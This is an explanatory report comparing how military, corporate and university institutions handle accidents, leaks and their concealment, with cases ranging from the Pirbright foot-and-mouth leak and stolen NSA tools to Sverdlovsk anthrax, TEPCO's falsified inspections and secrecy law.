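| Organization | Role at Pirbright | What it knew or did about the pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council | Owned the site and gave the institute its core funding | Owned pipes that needed money nobody had provided |
| Institute for Animal Health | Leased the site and ran the final treatment plant | Its safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste contained live virus |
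| Merial | Rented part of the site from the institute | Its site director agreed that live virus probably entered the pipes |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) | Licensed and inspected the site, and paid for about 65 percent of the institute's work there | Treated the pipes as part of the highest level of containment but let work continue without proof that they were sealed |

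Merial and the institute could each rely on the other's safeguard, Merial's disinfection upstream or the institute's treatment plant downstream, but both arrangements depended on the pipe between them. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), Merial had described problems with the drains in a letter to Defra in July 2004, and a minister later acknowledged a long dispute between Merial and the institute over who should pay. Whichever of them paid would have borne the cost of a repair that protected everyone, including the farmers, who had the most to lose but were not involved in the dispute.

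Defra could have settled the matter by stopping the work. But it was also the institute's main customer, so closing the laboratories would have interrupted research it was paying for. Merial had a similar internal conflict, because its site director also led on biological safety.

Later reviews reached much the same view. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* records that Callaghan (2007), who examined the rules for such laboratories, thought an independent regulator would have acted on Merial's letters. Anderson, in *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, blamed the whole regulatory system rather than one person. Christian Today's *Report says foot and mouth blamed on 'shabby' lab* quotes him describing "a creeping degradation of standards", another case of drift.

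The government accepted Spratt's recommendations and required both organizations to sterilize waste before it left the high-containment area, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007). The government later transferred inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which was not the institute's customer. These changes came too late to prevent a second leak at the site in November 2007.

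### Which causes recur

The table compares the published findings. "Not reported" means only that investigators did not publish evidence of the problem.

| Case | Production pressure | Weak supervision | Unclear responsibility | Untested procedures | Ignored warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dugway (military) | Some: staff cuts and competing missions | Yes | Yes: four chains of command | Yes: radiation doses and tests | Yes: earlier mishaps |
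| Fort Detrick (military) | Not reported | Yes | Yes: institute and base | Yes: drains checked once, in empty rooms | Yes: leaking tanks |
| UCLA (university) | Not reported | Yes | In practice: nobody enforced the rules | Yes: techniques learned by word of mouth | Yes: two burns and an inspection |
| Texas Tech (university) | Not reported | Yes | Yes: inspectors without authority | Yes: a batch 100 times the limit | Yes: the 30-gram near miss |
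| Tokaimura (company) | Yes: faster work and staff cuts | Yes | Not reported | Yes: unapproved mixing method | Not reported |
| Lanzhou (company) | Not reported | Probably | Not reported | Probably: nobody caught the failed disinfection | Not reported |
| Pirbright (shared) | Not reported, but money for repairs was short | Yes | Yes: the central problem | Yes: disinfection of Merial's waste | Yes: letters about the drains |

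Weak supervision and untested procedures appear in every type of institution. In all four biology cases, the weak point was a step meant to kill a pathogen or to contain waste until treatment had killed the pathogen in it. Outsiders were the first to notice: a customer of Dugway's, a cancer institute employee, people at a neighboring institute in Lanzhou, and a farmer near Pirbright. Any organization that handles such material needs to test its safeguards regularly, because staff can't see live bacteria in a drain or a vial as they would usually see a broken flask.

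Production pressure is clearest at JCO's Tokaimura plant, though staff cuts at Dugway had some of the same effect. JCO's managers wrote the dangerous shortcut into the company's manual, whereas managers at the two universities mostly failed to control what happened in the laboratory. The most distinctive university problem was a safety office that could see violations but could not make a professor correct them. Commanders at Dugway had all the authority they needed, but they sent headquarters reassuring reports. Sagan expected military units to protect their reputations in this way, although Fort Detrick's published findings do not show the same behavior.

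Investigators found unclear responsibility and ignored warnings at the military and university sites and at Pirbright, but reported neither at the two company plants. It may be easier to decide who must fix a drain when a single management runs the whole site. But the public account of Lanzhou is so short that it could easily have left out both problems, and two plants are too few to establish a pattern.

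The same faults are common at sites without serious accidents. UCLA had more than 2,000 laboratories, and its safety office knew that researchers in nearly all of them often went without lab coats, but only one fire killed anyone. An inspector who found missing lab coats, vague responsibilities and untested procedures at another university would have good reason to demand changes, but could not tell from those faults alone whether that university was more dangerous than others.

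## Escaped code, leaked tools and breached systems in computing

After Dugway's live anthrax shipments, the Army could at least list the laboratories that had received the spores. The owner of a stolen computer program usually cannot tell who has copies. Copying the program leaves the original in place, so nothing seems to be missing, and anyone who receives a copy can easily make more. The owner cannot recall the copies either. If the program exploits a weakness in other software, its maker can publish a correction, called a patch, but users have to install it. If the owners of 95 percent of ten million vulnerable computers do so, half a million remain exposed. The weights of an AI model are files that a thief can copy in the same way, and no patch would make a stolen copy harmless.

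Canada licenses laboratories that handle dangerous microbes and counts their accidents, but computing has hardly anything similar. Many countries require organizations to report thefts of personal data, and American listed companies must disclose breaches that would matter to investors. But a programmer generally needs no license to write code that spreads by itself or to keep a collection of hacking tools, and no register records accidents with such software by type of institution. The evidence is therefore limited to a few cases, most of which became well known because they went badly.

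### A student's worm and a professor's false patches

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly and do no damage. But he misjudged how often it would infect the same machine, and the copies piled up until many computers became unusable. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though that figure began as a guess.

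Within hours, a friend of Morris's at Harvard posted an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message until it was of little use. Researchers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. A Cornell commission concluded that Morris had probably acted alone and had ignored obvious risks. A court sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. In response to the worm, the Defense Department's research agency soon funded an emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University.

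Nobody at Cornell had reviewed Morris's experiment in advance. At the University of Minnesota in 2020, several people had a chance to object to a risky study, but it went ahead and a leading conference accepted it. Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, and his student Qiushi Wu wanted to know whether someone could slip a flaw into Linux by hiding it in a small, useful-looking patch. Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet, and its developers accept patches from strangers after checking them. In August 2020 the Minnesota researchers sent the developers several patches under two false names, without asking permission.

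Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, accepted nearly all of the Linux Foundation's account. The researchers sent five patches. One was a sincere attempt at a fix, sent under a false name by mistake. Another was meant to introduce a flaw but turned out to be valid because the researchers had misunderstood the code. The other three were faulty, and none got into Linux. The foundation's advisory board concluded that the developers' checks had worked. The conference's program committee was more cautious in its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), because the developers had not necessarily rejected the patches for their hidden flaws.

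The ethics review failed at several points. The researchers ran the experiment without first consulting the university's institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects. Four conference reviewers then rated their paper in the top 5 percent of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. The committee did not discuss the paper at its online meeting because all four reviewers wanted to accept it.

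Outsiders objected in November 2020, when the researchers posted a summary on Twitter. The conference chairs asked them to check with the university's board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects and was therefore outside its authority. The conference committee kept the paper, partly because of that decision, and learned only months later that the researchers had given the board too little detail. The conference and the university had each left part of the oversight to the other, much as Merial and its neighbor had at Pirbright.

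In April 2021 the same group sent more poor patches. These were apparently sincere, but a senior Linux developer suspected another trick and asked colleagues to stop accepting anything from the university. More than 80 developers helped check the group's earlier work, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Of the 435 contributions they examined, 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the department's leaders said they had learned the details only on April 21, five months after the first public objections. They suspended the research that day, and the researchers withdrew the paper within a week. The department called the study "ill-conceived" and apologized in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux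 Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that Michael Oakes, the university's incoming research chief, thought the department should oversee research like the Linux sting, rather than the human-subjects board. That would help only if departments knew what their professors were doing, and the department at Minnesota apparently didn't know.

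The conference promised a standing ethics committee with the power to reject papers. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied the four leading security conferences. Three had ethics committees by early 2026, but these could only advise the program chairs. USENIX Security began requiring an ethics section in 2025 and rejected more than 20 percent of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. Several researchers told Hantke and colleagues that too many rules could encourage mere compliance, such as having an AI model write the section. These checks also usually happen after the experiment, so they can block publication but can't prevent harm the experiment has already done.

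### Stuxnet and the stolen NSA tool

The United States and Israel almost certainly built Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although neither government has acknowledged it. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so the worm had to spread by itself to reach them, and it also spread to computers outside the plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Accounts differ on whether a coding error let the worm out of the plant or it spread from the Iranian companies it had infected first. A small Belarusian security firm discovered it while helping an Iranian customer in June 2010, about a year after the first large wave of infections.

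Stuxnet infected many more computers than Morris's worm but did much less accidental damage. Its makers designed it to do damage only if it found the particular industrial equipment used at Natanz, and to stop spreading after a date in 2012. The oil company Chevron found the worm on its network and reported no harm. The design is some evidence that a secret state program can take care to protect bystanders from accidents. But the makers could not stop anyone who obtained a copy from studying the code and learning how to damage machinery with software.

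The US National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, suffered a far more harmful loss. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the agency. In April 2017 the group released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. It warned the company after learning of the theft, and Microsoft published a patch a month before the tool became public.

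Many organizations had not installed the patch by May 2017, when hackers used the tool stolen from the NSA in WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The tool accounts for only part of that sum because NotPetya also spread by other means, and the attackers are more to blame than the NSA.

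The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret still resembles the incentive problem economists describe in firms. The agency got the intelligence, while hospitals and shipping companies bore much of the risk that someone else would obtain the tool. The government has never publicly explained how the tools got out. Symantec later found that a hacking group widely linked to China was using related NSA tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

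### The CIA's review of its own loss

The CIA is a civilian agency, so its record is evidence about secret state organizations rather than armed forces. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the breach the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that an employee had taken the material in spring 2016, but it could not tell how much because the center's network did not record what users did. It estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

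The task force described day-to-day security as "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords and could see most of the sensitive tools, whether or not they needed them. Old data stayed available indefinitely. The center had put building new tools ahead of protecting them and had no plan for limiting the damage if they leaked. The task force blamed a culture that had too often "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". The criticism would be less surprising of a university laboratory or a software startup, and it suggests that people who invent things may develop similar habits even inside a spy agency.

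The network met all of the agency's security requirements at the time of the theft. This is a clear case of an organization that complied with its rules but had a poor safety culture. The network's managers could decide how strictly to police themselves, because the CIA let units run their own "mission systems" outside the control of its main computing office. No single officer was responsible for the security of all the agency's systems, so, the task force wrote, nobody was accountable. The center did, however, keep the finished versions of its tools in a better-guarded folder, which the task force thought WikiLeaks had probably not obtained.

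The damage to outsiders is mostly unknown. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a Washington Post report that the CIA had to shut down some intelligence operations. In 2024 a court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

The review was unusually frank, but the CIA wrote it for internal use. The public can read parts of it only because it became evidence in a court case and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Wyden attributed the failures partly to intelligence agencies' exemption from the cybersecurity orders that bind other federal agencies, CPO Magazine reports.

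### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft used to confirm users' identities. Because of a separate flaw, the key could open essentially any account in Microsoft's email service for organizations.

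The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The intruders used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and intended to retire in March 2021. But Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage that year, and it had not finished automating the process. Other major cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the intrusion, so the Board's criticism does not apply to the whole industry.

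The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for detailed activity logs, and its analysts had written their own alarm for unusual access to mailboxes. Few other victims, if any, had bought those logs. The Commerce Department could not review what the hackers had done on its accounts, because Microsoft had not collected the data for customers on cheaper plans. Microsoft's staff worked through 46 hypotheses but lacked the records to establish how or when the key was stolen.

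Microsoft also misled its customers about the cause of the theft. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material", but they could have led customers to conclude that Microsoft had found and closed the gap.

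The Board gave seven reasons for its judgment, and some are stronger than others. The neglected keys and the uncorrected statement are direct evidence of what managers did when security took time or caused embarrassment. Two of the other reasons are weaker. One was a separate Russian intrusion that the Board had not investigated. The other was that so many people depend on Microsoft that it should meet the highest standards, which is a reason to expect more of the company rather than evidence of a failing. Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, had told all staff in 2002 to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and in 2024 the Board suggested that the company consider the same choice.

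Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress in June 2024. The company made more activity logs available at no extra charge and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. A year later, hackers exploited a flaw in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed to break into hundreds of organizations, including the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons. The incomplete patch is some evidence that Microsoft's culture stayed the same, but not proof, since any company with so many products will have flaws.

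The Board did not last long enough to check, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, and its seats were still empty in November 2026. Hanson (2026) explains in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that it had never been very powerful. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, it could take up a case only if a senior official assigned it, and a leading Republican complained that it had no safeguard against conflicts of interest. Two bills in Congress would create a successor, one of them with subpoena power, but both will lapse unless they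 pass by January 3, 2027.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who noticed, and when | What the institution disclosed | Harm to outsiders | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (university) | Administrators elsewhere, within hours | Findings of a Cornell inquiry | Thousands of unusable computers | Fixes within about a day, then a response center |
| Minnesota study (university) | Outsiders, after three months, from the researchers' own announcement | A full account, after a public dispute | Many hours of developers' time | Paper withdrawn, ethics committees at conferences |
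| Stuxnet (state) | A Belarusian firm, after about a year | Nothing | Little outside Iran | None made public |
| NSA tool (military) | Unknown, but the thieves announced it | A private warning to Microsoft | Disrupted hospitals and part of over $10 billion in damage | Microsoft's patch |
| CIA tools (civilian intelligence) | WikiLeaks announced it after about a year | A redacted report, through a court case | Mostly unknown | Recommendations, with results unpublished |
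| Microsoft key (firm) | A customer, about a month after the hackers began reading email | Prompt notices, but an error left uncorrected for six months | Stolen email from 22 organizations | Key revoked within three weeks, then wider reforms |

The CIA and Microsoft both failed to detect their own losses. The CIA found out because WikiLeaks publicized the loss, and the agency's task force admitted that it might still not have known if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet. Secret agencies have probably had other losses that no one has noticed. But State Department analysts caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed in its own service, so government bodies are not always worse at detection.

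The harm depended heavily on what each institution held. The NSA's tool was dangerous because it was made to break into computers, and Microsoft's key was dangerous because so many organizations used Microsoft's email. The hackers who stole the key seem to have limited the damage by choosing their targets carefully. The incidents at Cornell and Minnesota did less harm than the NSA's tool, but neither university had a comparable stockpile to guard. Their weakness was that a student or professor could experiment on other people's systems without anyone in authority knowing.

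Universities were the most open once a problem became public, and state agencies were the least. Microsoft looks worse beside the NSA than it may deserve, because an outside board examined the company and published its findings, whereas no comparable public review of the NSA's loss exists. Two failures in November 2026 give a more even comparison, though neither seems to have involved hackers. When Microsoft's email service broke down for most of a day, the company published a preliminary report tracing the failure to a faulty July update, a surge in traffic and servers that were already offline. The NSA's classified network went down the same week, and the agency issued a brief statement citing routine maintenance. Hanson points out that both organizations were left to investigate themselves.

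## Secrecy rules and how long accidents stayed hidden

How soon outsiders learn about an accident depends partly on what an institution can lawfully keep secret. Governments classify information, companies protect trade secrets, and universities expect researchers to publish. Most secrecy rules are meant to keep useful knowledge from enemies or competitors, but institutions can also use them to hide mistakes.

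### Military classification

The main American rules are in *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009). Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if they can describe how its release could damage national security. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, the last for information whose release could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Officials normally set the classification to expire within 10 years, or 25 for more sensitive material, though key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer. Under the "need-to-know" rule, people with a security clearance can see classified information only if they need it for a particular task.

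The order prohibits officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Outsiders have little ability to enforce this ban because they cannot see what officials have classified. People with access may challenge a classification, and the order prohibits retaliation against them, but many of them work for the organization that would be embarrassed.

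Nuclear information has stricter rules. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made data on making nuclear weapons, producing their material or generating nuclear power secret from the moment anyone created them. Specialists call such data "born classified" because no official has to decide to classify them. The rule applies even to data that the government does not own, so a university physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home would create an official secret. The government has since declassified most information about civilian reactors.

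Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can also forbid an applicant to disclose an invention that a government agency considers dangerous to national security. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that officials must renew each secrecy order every year in peacetime, and that an inventor who breaks one risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The list of sensitive subjects is classified, but a 1971 version that has since been released included inflatable boats and solar generators. Inventors rarely challenge the orders in court.

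Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which collects patent office figures, lists 6,471 invention secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Officials imposed 674 new orders over the previous five years, 76 of them on private inventors. Most of the rest covered work by the government or its contractors, so the orders mainly extend military secrecy to companies that already work for the military.

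### Trade secrets and company lawyers

A company can keep a trade secret indefinitely without an official's approval. American law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Companies, including AI developers, extend this protection by having employees and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover someone who tells a journalist about a danger that breaks no law.

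After an accident, a company may also have its lawyers run the investigation. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege can cover what employees tell company lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege protects the conversations but not the underlying facts, so a court can still question the employees. Staff may speak more frankly to the lawyers, but the company can withhold the analysis that would most help other firms with the same equipment.

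Companies can protect trade secrets and still give safety warnings. American workplace rules let a chemical manufacturer keep an ingredient's identity secret, but the manufacturer must reveal it to a doctor treating a poisoned worker in an emergency. Company biology laboratories have fewer duties of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that federal biosafety policies generally did not cover privately funded research, apart from the law on select agents. A company that has an accident with a pathogen not on the select agent list may therefore have no federal biosafety office to report it to.

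### Publication at universities

Academics build their careers on publication, so secrecy harms them more than it harms most company scientists. American policy has largely protected open publication since 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification if it needs to control them. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and excludes companies' proprietary research. The 2009 order on classification also exempts basic research from classification if it is not clearly related to national security.

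This openness applies much more to findings than to accidents. A paper about a new vaccine seldom mentions accidents during the research, such as a needle piercing a researcher's glove.

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own work. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could cause disease. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Journalists attended, and the debate was public. In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines that bind institutions receiving its money for such research. Companies could choose whether to follow them.

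Asilomar is good evidence that academics can slow down before an accident forces them to. It is weaker evidence about secrecy or misuse, because the participants restricted experiments rather than publications and largely set aside biological weapons. Many of them later thought they had overestimated the danger, so the lack of a disaster does not show that the precautions prevented one.

The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012 was about whether to publish results that scientists already had. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with NIH funding, had separately altered H5N1 influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread between people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity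 recommended that both teams publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone could make the virus, or that a less careful laboratory would copy the work and let the virus escape. Officials also had no practical way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's but by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months, though the Dutch government first required Fouchier to obtain an export license. The laboratories had already taken the risk of an accident by the time the board saw the papers,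 so it could influence only who learned the method.

### When secrecy helps and when it harms

In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a paper showing that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it an excellent moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can keep going. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have developed quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Most of the physicists who withheld such papers worked at universities, and they began before the government asked them to. Journals agreed to print the papers later with their original dates so that the physicists would not lose credit.

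Secrecy within the bomb project was more dangerous. Quist mentions an allegation that compartmentalized work nearly caused a criticality accident at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The physicist Richard Feynman, who visited Oak Ridge, later recalled that workers there did not know that uranium dissolved in water can go critical in much smaller amounts than dry uranium. The safe limits were sensitive because they gave clues about how much material a bomb needed, but the people storing the uranium needed to know them to store it safely.

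Secrecy about accidents usually causes harm, although keeping a bomb design from an enemy can prevent it. Hiding an accident, like withholding a safety limit from a worker, keeps warnings from people in danger. It also keeps lessons from other laboratories and protects whoever was at fault. This is one reason units with their own interests to protect learn slowly from accidents, as Sagan found in the nuclear forces.

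### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, and drifted south on the wind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and posters warned people not to eat meat that hadn't been inspected. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. Doctors identified the disease on April 11, but the military did not tell even local health authorities how the outbreak had started, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

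More people may have died because of this delay, since anthrax can take weeks to appear and antibiotics can prevent it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died. At least 27 of them first felt ill on April 12 or later, ten days or more after the release. With a prompt and honest warning, doctors could have given antibiotics to everyone downwind. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 47,000 people, but they began well over a week after the release and didn't know exactly who had been exposed.

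The first public report appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The newspaper report gave few details and put deaths in the thousands. American intelligence agencies re-examined satellite images and intercepted messages, and soon suspected an airborne release from the military site. The Soviet government maintained its account, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found the account plausible and told the Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

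Russian journalists reopened the case in 1990. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, publicly blamed the military. Meselson then led a team to the city, where they interviewed families, read names on gravestones and mapped where victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long running south from the laboratory, and April 2 was the only day that fitted both the wind and the timing of the illnesses. This is very strong evidence of an airborne release, and it persuaded Meselson. Former workers in the Soviet program later revealed that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. A Russian general was still denying the military's responsibility in 1998.

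### TEPCO's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electric utility, hid cracks and other defects in its reactors for years. It had hired a subsidiary of the American company General Electric to inspect the reactors. On July 3, 2000, one of the inspectors wrote to the Japanese government that TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The cracks were unrelated to the meltdowns there in 2011, which followed a tsunami.

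The regulator handled the letter badly. It asked TEPCO about the allegation the next day, and TEPCO said it could not confirm it. Inspectors who visited that September found nothing. Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement* reports that, by some accounts, TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment, which would explain the inspectors' failure. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reports that in December the regulator sent TEPCO documents containing the informant's name, against government policy.

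The case advanced when GE began to cooperate. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* records that the two companies agreed in March 2002 on a joint inquiry centered on their legal departments. In May, GE told TEPCO about 24 more suspicious cases. On August 29, 2002, almost 26 months after the inspector's letter, the regulator and TEPCO announced 29 possible falsifications. TEPCO's chairman, president and three other senior figures said they would resign, and the company published its final report in September. The lawyers' role did not keep the main findings secret, and TEPCO could not control all the evidence because GE had its own records.

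The regulator's preliminary review found that six of the cases might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, five involved neglect or falsified results, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. It found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to technical disagreements between TEPCO and GE. It also said that none of the cases directly posed a serious danger. But the announcement was incomplete. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 falsifications at its nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. The time limit for punishing the company had probably passed.

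### An infection at Texas A&M

On February 9, 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, into a chamber. She usually worked with tuberculosis, which spreads through the air, and had no training in working with *Brucella*. She wore a respirator but only loose-fitting glasses, and the bacteria probably entered through her eyes while she cleaned the chamber. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and recorded 47 faults, but they could not have known about the exposure because she had not yet fallen ill.

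A laboratory confirmed the worker's brucellosis on April 16, and the worker told the university. *Brucella* was a select agent, so the university had to report the infection to the CDC immediately, but did not. In November 2006 Congress's auditors visited and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. The officials who knew about the infection were in the room and did not mention it, according to the GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007). The university later gave the auditors an accident report dated June 2006 that discussed events from 2007. The university did not explain the discrepancy.

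The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* reports that the Sunshine Project, the campaign group that had uncovered other laboratory accidents, discovered the infection in documents it obtained through a Texas public records request. Under pressure from the group, the university told the CDC in April 2007, 14 months after the exposure. CDC investigators then found missing vials, unauthorized staff and signs that other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. According to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007), the university said it thought it had to report only confirmed illnesses. That could explain why it did not report the Q fever exposures, but not why it did not report the brucellosis, which was a confirmed illness.

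The CDC stopped all of Texas A&M's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine, then a record for such violations. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the law allowed $500,000 for each of more than a dozen violations, so the fine could have exceeded $6 million. The Sunshine Project's director thought bad publicity was a stronger deterrent than the fine.

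### Comparing the delays

| | Sverdlovsk (military) | TEPCO (firm) | Texas A&M (public university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | April 1979 | A defect found in 1989, among others | February 2006 |
| First known disclosure to outsiders | October 1979, after 6 months | July 2000, after about 11 years | April 2007, after 14 months |
| Official public admission | May 1992, after 13 years | August 2002, after about 13 years | April 2007, after 14 months |
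| Who disclosed it | Émigrés, then Russian journalists and a president | A contractor's inspector | A campaign group |

The university kept its secret for the shortest time, but it is not clear that the military kept its secret longer than the firm did. TEPCO's secrecy lasted about 30 years if counted from its oldest falsification, from 1977, or a little over two years if counted from the inspector's letter. The harm also differed greatly. Dozens of people died at Sverdlovsk, one worker fell ill at Texas A&M, and the regulator found no immediate danger at TEPCO's plants. The cases come from three countries and different decades, so the differences may reflect Soviet censorship, Japanese regulation or Texas law more than the type of institution.

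Even without those problems, three chosen cases could not show how often each type of institution conceals accidents or how long they usually stay hidden. Nobody knows how many accidents each type had, or how many remain hidden. Suppose one institution conceals 20 accidents and all of them come out after ten years, while another conceals 20 and only two ever come out, both after one year. Judged by the known cases, the second institution would seem to disclose accidents ten times as quickly, even though 18 of its accidents never came out.

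### What has broken secrecy

| Route | Military programs | Firms | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors | Present for select agents, often absent for weapons work | Strong in licensed industries, weak for much private biology | Present for select agents, with gaps in state workplace law |
| Public records requests | Possible, but officials can withhold classified records | Only for records that a government agency holds | Available at most public universities, rarely at private ones |
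| Whistleblowers | Risk prosecution if they tell the public secrets | Have some legal protection, but risk their jobs or a lawsuit | Often depend on the person they would report |
| Courts | Limited by the government's right to withhold military secrets | Can demand internal documents, except privileged ones | Much the same as for firms, though states have some immunity |
| Journalists | Depend heavily on leaks and declassified files | Depend on insiders and court records | Can also use records requests at public universities |
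| Defectors | Have exposed foreign programs | Former employees are the nearest equivalent | Former students and staff are the nearest equivalent |

Inspectors did not discover the hidden event in any of the three cases. The CDC visited Texas A&M too early, the Japanese regulator examined a reactor that TEPCO may already have repaired, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had signed, provided no inspectors. Inspections can still find poor conditions, but they are much less effective at detecting an event that has left no visible trace.

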